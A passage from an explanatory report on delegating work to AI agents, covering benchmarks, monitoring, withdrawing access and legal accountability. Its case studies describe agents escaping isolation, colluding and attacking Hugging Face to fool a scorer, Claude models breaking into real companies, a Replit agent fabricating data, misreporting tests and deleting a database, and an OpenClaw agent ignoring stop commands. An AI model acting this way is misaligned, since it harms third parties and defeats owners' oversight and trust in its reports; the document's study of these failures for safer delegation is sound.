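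### Paid projects and overnight work

Agents have made faster progress on work that has a definite end. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That was about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

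A failure rate of nearly 59% can be acceptable for a project that somebody inspects before using, though not for sending emails to customers. Suppose the shop's owner would pay a freelancer $200 for a short product video. An agent's attempt costs $10, and judging it takes half an hour, worth $15. At a 41.3% success rate, the attempt costs $25 in total and saves an average of about $83 in freelancer fees. At 2.5%, it would have saved only $5, so the owner would have done better to hire the freelancer at once. This assumes that the owner can recognize a bad video and that the job resembles the ones in the index.

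In freelance projects, the client's brief describes what to deliver but leaves the agent to choose how. The agent has little reason to contact strangers or spend money, and its work can reach the public only after the client accepts it.

Some programmers use agents overnight in the same way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes ready for review in the morning. These agents study errors in Nuro's driving software, propose a fix, run experiments and try again. The engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, and the agents try to improve a number that measures whether a change has helped.

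Anthropic reports a similar arrangement in *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*. It gave Claude descriptions of eight circuits and a program that checked and scored each design. Claude worked largely alone and improved on the best published circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

Both cases depend on a score that is hard to raise without doing the job well. Nuro's engineers still read the proposed changes, so they may notice if an agent has found another way to raise the score.

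### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent worked in an environment that was supposed to isolate it from the others, and had to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of test software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be used to break in.

About 1,200 of the agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

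The agents mainly wanted to pass the test. They had already worked out the answers to submit, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't built such a check, so their answers would have passed without any attack. Some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing to gather information for the others.

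METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment. At least one agent judged it malicious and refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The evidence is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

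### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and by September had found four similar incidents, involving four Claude models. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic wrote in its first report, in July, that the exercises were open-ended and prescribed no method. The instructions didn't state which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

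Anthropic's September assessment describes what followed:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts, but stopped once it realized that they were real.
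- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't.

Anthropic identified what it calls biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task when it could do harm. It found no attempt to hide the evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

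In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty setup, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do harm when the real-world setting was made clearer, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when it was given hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

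These incidents also support Claude Code's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the automated reviewer in its auto mode. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

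### Competence, specification and restraint

These cases went wrong for different reasons. In a failure of competence, the agent tries to do what its owner wants but does it badly. In a failure of specification, it follows the assignment, but the assignment doesn't express what the owner wants. In a failure of restraint, the agent has good reason to think an action is off limits and takes it anyway.

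Anthropic's reruns show how to tell the last two apart. Opus 4.7 acted differently when it had better information about authorization, so a clearer assignment would probably have helped. The same information changed little for Mythos 5, which mainly lacked restraint. The classifications below are judgments, and so are the limits, because nobody has rerun most of these cases with the limit in place.

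| Case | Main failure | Limit most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sells below cost | Competence | Checkout software that rejects such prices |
| Mona orders 3,000 gloves | Competence | A cap on quantities, based on past orders |
| GPT-6.2 Astra makes no sales | Specification | None; a longer trial would have been more useful |
| Qwen 3.8 invoices strangers | Specification and restraint | No invoice without an order |
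| Fable 5 fixes prices | Specification and restraint | No messages to competitors |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Specification and restraint | A list of permitted targets, and no internet connection |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Restraint | Isolation that works, and a way to report an impossible task |
| Mythos 5 spreads harmful software | Restraint | No internet connection |

Better models and tools reduce mistakes, as they did in Project Vend's second phase. They don't automatically make an agent less likely to break rules, and they can increase the harm when it does. Claudius could give away a refrigerator's worth of stock, but breaking into Hugging Face took considerable skill. An owner who widens a delegation because a new model makes fewer mistakes should separately check what the model does when a rule blocks its goal.

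### How far the security tests apply elsewhere

The security tests were probably unusual. The developers had told the agents to attack something, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards against hacking that its released models have. Anthropic's models had also been told that nothing they did could reach the real world. Anthropic thinks the behavior seen in these tests is unlikely in ordinary use. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that these cases are about containment, and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*).

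The incidents seem to have been rare, probably because few runs created the conditions for them. The three that Anthropic first disclosed involved six of about 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Most of those runs probably didn't combine an open connection with a task that the model couldn't finish legitimately. When Anthropic recreated that combination in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

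Containment failures can't explain every case either. In a separate test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, who also investigated the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last such warning.

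A similar pattern appeared in business, where nobody had asked for an attack. The agent that invoiced strangers was trying to raise a number, and when a limit got in its way, it found a method the limit didn't cover. Its reasoning about why this was legitimate resembles the reasoning Anthropic found in its own models. This suggests that agents under pressure to reach a target sometimes treat a limit as an obstacle, in ordinary work as well as in security tests. However, the stakes were far lower and the models were different, so the case doesn't show that a shop's agent would commit crimes to keep refunds low.

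So the 80% and 30% figures can't be used to estimate how often a customer service agent will misbehave, but the conditions that produced them are worth avoiding. One is a target that the agent can't meet honestly. The shop's assignment requires decisions on 95% of refund requests within three working days. If the courier's tracking site goes down for a week, the agent can't check whether parcels have arrived and could meet the target only by guessing. The owner can add a line saying that a missed deadline is acceptable if the agent reports the reason, and then has to accept missed deadlines when the agent does so.

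## Supervising, narrowing and withdrawing a delegation

Once the shop's agent sends replies and pays refunds on its own, the owner no longer sees each action before it happens, so they need another way to find problems. They should decide in advance which problems will lead them to restrict what the agent may do on its own. The owner can also take back all of the work, but that involves more than switching the agent off.

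### Watching an agent that no longer asks

Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. Watching the shop's agent continuously would take the owner about as long as approving everything it does, and IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale. The owner can instead read a random sample of decisions each week and set up alerts for unusual events. Alerts catch only the kinds of trouble the owner anticipated. The sample can reveal other kinds, though it may miss rare ones.

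Samples and alerts both depend on an activity log. For each tool call, the log should include the time, the details, the result and the customer message that led to it. The software around the model should write the log, and the agent should be unable to edit it. An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute. Claude Code, for example, displays a summary of its reasoning and a to-do list while it works, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. These help a user follow the work, but a ticked item doesn't prove that the task is done.

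Evidence from outside the agent is better than the agent's own report. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup by email. The agent used his doorbell camera to confirm that the cleaner had come. The shop's owner could similarly compare the agent's list of refunds with the payment company's statement.

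Alerts should cover unusually low numbers as well as high ones. The $500 daily cap will stop a surge in refunds, but nothing in the payment system reacts when refunds fall, as they would if the agent began steering customers towards discounts. Suppose the agent pays an average of 20 refunds a day, and the number varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution). An alert at ten or fewer would go off by chance about four times a year. If steering cut the average to ten a day, the alert would have a 58% chance of going off on the first day and a 93% chance of going off within three days. Refunds also fall when fewer customers write in, so the owner should check the day's mail before concluding that the agent's behavior has changed.

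A checkpoint is a point where the agent must wait until somebody has looked at its work. The word can also mean a saved copy of the work, and it makes sense to combine the two. Before the agent replaces the shop's standard replies, for example, the software could save the old ones and wait for the owner to read the new ones.

The owner also needs a way to interrupt the agent from anywhere, without relying on the agent's cooperation. Anthropic recommends that developers let users reliably see what an agent is doing and easily redirect it. It advises against laws that would require people to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for people who are watching, but an alert doesn't help an owner who is asleep. Greenstein said he wasn't sure he would let an agent answer customer feedback overnight. The shop's agent could hold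 its overnight replies until morning, with little inconvenience to most customers.

One person can supervise only so many agents, a limit managers call the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues argue that someone needs to establish this limit for agents, taking fatigue and errors into account. If each agent requires ten minutes of reading a day and the owner has half an hour, the limit is three, with no time left to investigate an alert.

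### When agents stop themselves

Agents sometimes stop to consult their users without being required to. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing passwords or access (12%) and getting approval before acting (11%).

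So only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. The others were mostly about what the user wanted or what the agent needed to continue. Requests for access deserve more thought than they usually get, because an owner who pastes in a password so the agent can continue also widens the delegation.

Anthropic interprets the pattern as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. The data predate the switch to auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working without asking, so Claude Code may stop less often now.

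An agent can't stop to ask about a problem it doesn't recognize, so counting its questions is useful but doesn't replace other monitoring. If the shop's agent used to ask for help with ten messages a week and asks for none after a model update, it may have become more capable, or it may be guessing. The owner can find out by reading its replies to the kinds of message it used to ask about.

### The Replit database

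In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. About a week into the project, the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Warning signs preceded the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports and had misreported the results of a software test. Gizmodo reported that it had also built a fake algorithm to make the application appear to work, and that it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" the day before the deletion. None of this destroyed anything, but Lemkin relied on the agent's reports to know the state of the work. Once he knew that some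 were false, he had good reason to take away its access or at least make his own copy of the data.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only in his instructions. The application also used one database for both testing and live data, so the agent could destroy live records while working on what he thought was a test version.

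The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim from an agent. An owner should know how to restore a backup without the agent's help, and should have done it at least once.

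Fortune also reported the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the real cause, so the log is better evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases deals with the main fault because it doesn't rely on the agent obeying instructions. SaaStr thought the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze. Lemkin had gone back to working with the same agent, and on July 20 it broke another freeze.

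### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She had tried the agent on a small practice inbox for weeks before letting it look at her real one. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed.

Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to fit the model's limit on text, and it lost her instruction in the process. According to a screenshot described by Willison (2026), at 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It went on deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down all its processes.

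The earliest warning was the move from a small inbox to a large one. OpenClaw's weeks of success with the small inbox were weak evidence that it could handle the large one, because the small inbox had never forced it to condense its instructions. The first visible sign of trouble was the agent's list of commands, which included a "nuclear option" for trashing nearly everything older than a certain date. Yue had taken some care, removing all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

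Much of the damage was probably reversible, because the commands moved messages to Gmail's trash, which normally keeps them for 30 days. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* also describes a case that was harder to undo. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave his OpenClaw agent access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unwanted messages. He could stop it from sending more, but the recipients had already seen those.

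Afterwards, Yue's agent apologized and saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. But that rule is another instruction, which the agent could also lose or ignore. Her messages telling it to stop also depended on the agent obeying them. She could have used her phone to cut off its access through her Google account, which would probably have been faster than running to the computer.

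### Rules for narrowing

Software can narrow some delegations automatically. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Three in a row is the stronger sign of a problem. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions even if the agent did nothing wrong. Three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, though they could happen if the reviewer misunderstood the job. A single block is routine, and according to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include one.

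Software can also cancel an agent's credentials when its record worsens. The safest arrangement is to give the agent a key for issuing refunds that expires every night. A small program renews the key only if the previous day's refunds match the payment company's statement and no alert is unanswered. If the program breaks, the key expires and customers wait for their refunds. A permanent key that a program cancels after a bad day is riskier, because the agent would keep the key if the program failed.

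Other failures need a person's judgment. The example rules below depend on what the failure suggests about the rest of the agent's work.

| What happened | What the owner does | Before restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label or a clumsy sentence | Corrects it and adds it to the record | No change needed |
| A wrong delivery date in a sent reply | Moves replies of that kind back to drafts | Finds the cause; the agent passes the test for widening again |
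| A refund that the policy doesn't allow | Pauses the refund key but leaves routine replies alone | Checks all refunds since the last good sample; the agent passes the test again |
| A harmful practice that the assignment allowed | Stops the practice and rewrites the assignment | Tries the new wording on old messages |
| The agent gets around a limit, such as by splitting a $90 refund in two | Withdraws every permission that affects customers or money | Enforces the limit in software and starts again from drafts |
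| The agent fabricates records, ignores a command to stop or leaks customers' data | Ends the delegation | Starts any replacement at stage 1, with a different setup |

An agent that misreads a courier's website may still label mail well, so it makes sense to pause only the work that went wrong. But an agent that splits a refund to avoid one limit might evade any other limit too. Fabricated records are worse, because the owner can no longer rely on the agent's reports to find other problems. By this rule, Lemkin would have ended the delegation before he lost the database.

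When the cause is unclear, the owner should pause more permissions than seems necessary and restore them as the facts emerge. Pausing is often cheap. For example, moving the "Where is my parcel?" replies back to drafts takes about 15 extra minutes of the owner's time a day, worth $7.50. If another serious mistake would cost $80, a two-day pause costing $15 is worthwhile if it has more than about a one in five chance of preventing one.

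Written rules also protect against overreaction. An owner who shuts down the whole agent over one wrong delivery date also loses the mail labeling, which had nothing to do with the error.

### Taking the work back

Ending a delegation takes more than changing a setting. Tightening an app's permissions in ChatGPT doesn't revoke access already granted at the provider. OpenAI also says a setting may cover only one connected account. An owner who restricts the shop's mailbox could therefore leave a personal mailbox in the same app open. In company workspaces, limits on an app's actions don't necessarily apply to information ChatGPT retrieves from a synced copy of the data. Memory and data retention have separate controls.

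To withdraw a delegation completely, the shop's owner would need to:

1. Stop the agent, any scheduled tasks and any helpers it has started.
2. Disconnect each account from the assistant, then remove the assistant's access at the email, shop and payment providers.
3. Cancel its keys and payment cards, and change any password it has seen.
4. Look for things it left behind, such as mail-forwarding rules, unused discount codes and half-finished refunds.
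5. List the promises it made to customers, which the shop still has to keep.

The first three steps might take an hour if the owner has a list of what the agent can reach, and much longer without one. The best time to make the list is when granting access.

Once a delegation is withdrawn, a person has to do the work. If writing a reply takes three minutes, a hundred messages a day take five hours, and the owner has probably filled those hours with other things. The owner may also be out of practice. In the 1999 experiment, people recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions. Somebody who hasn't handled a refund for a year may have forgotten how the payment system works, or never learned how to use the new version.

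Losing context can be worse than losing skill, because practice doesn't restore context. The agent may have promised one customer a replacement in March and reworded a standard reply after a complaint in June. Unless the log gives the reasons, the owner can't tell which of the agent's habits are worth keeping. SaaStr warns that companies often find AI-written software hard for people to understand and extend, so an owner who stops using a coding agent may similarly be left with a program that nobody can maintain.

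As a precaution, the owner can switch the agent off once a month and answer a day's mail by hand. That takes five hours, or $150 at $30 an hour, so a small shop might answer only twenty messages, which takes an hour and costs $30. The exercise keeps the owner familiar with the tools and shows whether the instructions would make sense to a person. It also makes withdrawal more realistic, because an owner who can't manage without the agent will be tempted to overlook a failure that should end the delegation.

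Withdrawal can happen in stages. The owner can first move the agent back to drafting replies, so that it no longer contacts customers directly. Reviewing the drafts lets the owner relearn the job and takes much less time than writing every reply from scratch. But this works only if the drafts are still trustworthy. After a data leak or fabricated records, the owner would do better to stop using the agent and post a notice that replies will take three days.

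### Who answers for the agent's acts

An agent can't pay compensation or lose a license, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's inbox at a technology conference in March 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She uses "accountability laundering" to mean companies' habit of blaming an algorithm when something goes wrong. She wants an audit that traces the whole chain of events and establishes who was responsible.

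More than one party is often responsible. Replit let its agent reach live data, and Masad called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. But Lemkin had kept using the agent after it gave him false reports. If the loss had been permanent, the people in the database would reasonably have complained to SaaStr, which chose the tool, and SaaStr could then have complained to Replit. Similarly, the shop's customers will expect the shop to put things right, whatever the terms of its contract with the agent's supplier.

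Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding the systems' limits, resisting the tendency to over-rely on them, and being able to interrupt them. Under the Act, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Yue was able to interrupt her agent only by running to another computer, which suggests how demanding the standard of effective oversight could be.

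These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028. The business federation FEDIL lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties.

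The stand-alone category covers uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. An agent that answers a shop's mail is unlikely to qualify, but one that recommended dismissing a worker, as Luna did in San Francisco, probably would if it did so in the EU. The delay affects only duties under the AI Act, so a shop that sends a customer false information is still subject to ordinary consumer law.

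Singapore has taken a voluntary approach specific to agents. Its digital ministry, MDDI, launched IMDA's framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organizations. IMDA holds that people must remain accountable even though they can't watch everything their agents do. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a May update added practices and case studies on agents from outside suppliers and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

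The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. In May, member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked how the ministry would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public, and what would lead it to make the standards enforceable in high-risk sectors. The written answer, MDDI (2026), again described the framework as guidance.

Neither the EU's rule nor Singapore's framework sets out who should do what in a small shop, so the owner has to decide. The owner can list on one page who reads the weekly sample, who receives the alerts, who can cancel the refund key and who writes to customers after a mistake. An owner who works alone does all of these jobs, so before a two-week holiday they should either give someone else the means to stop the agent or move it back to writing drafts and let the replies wait.
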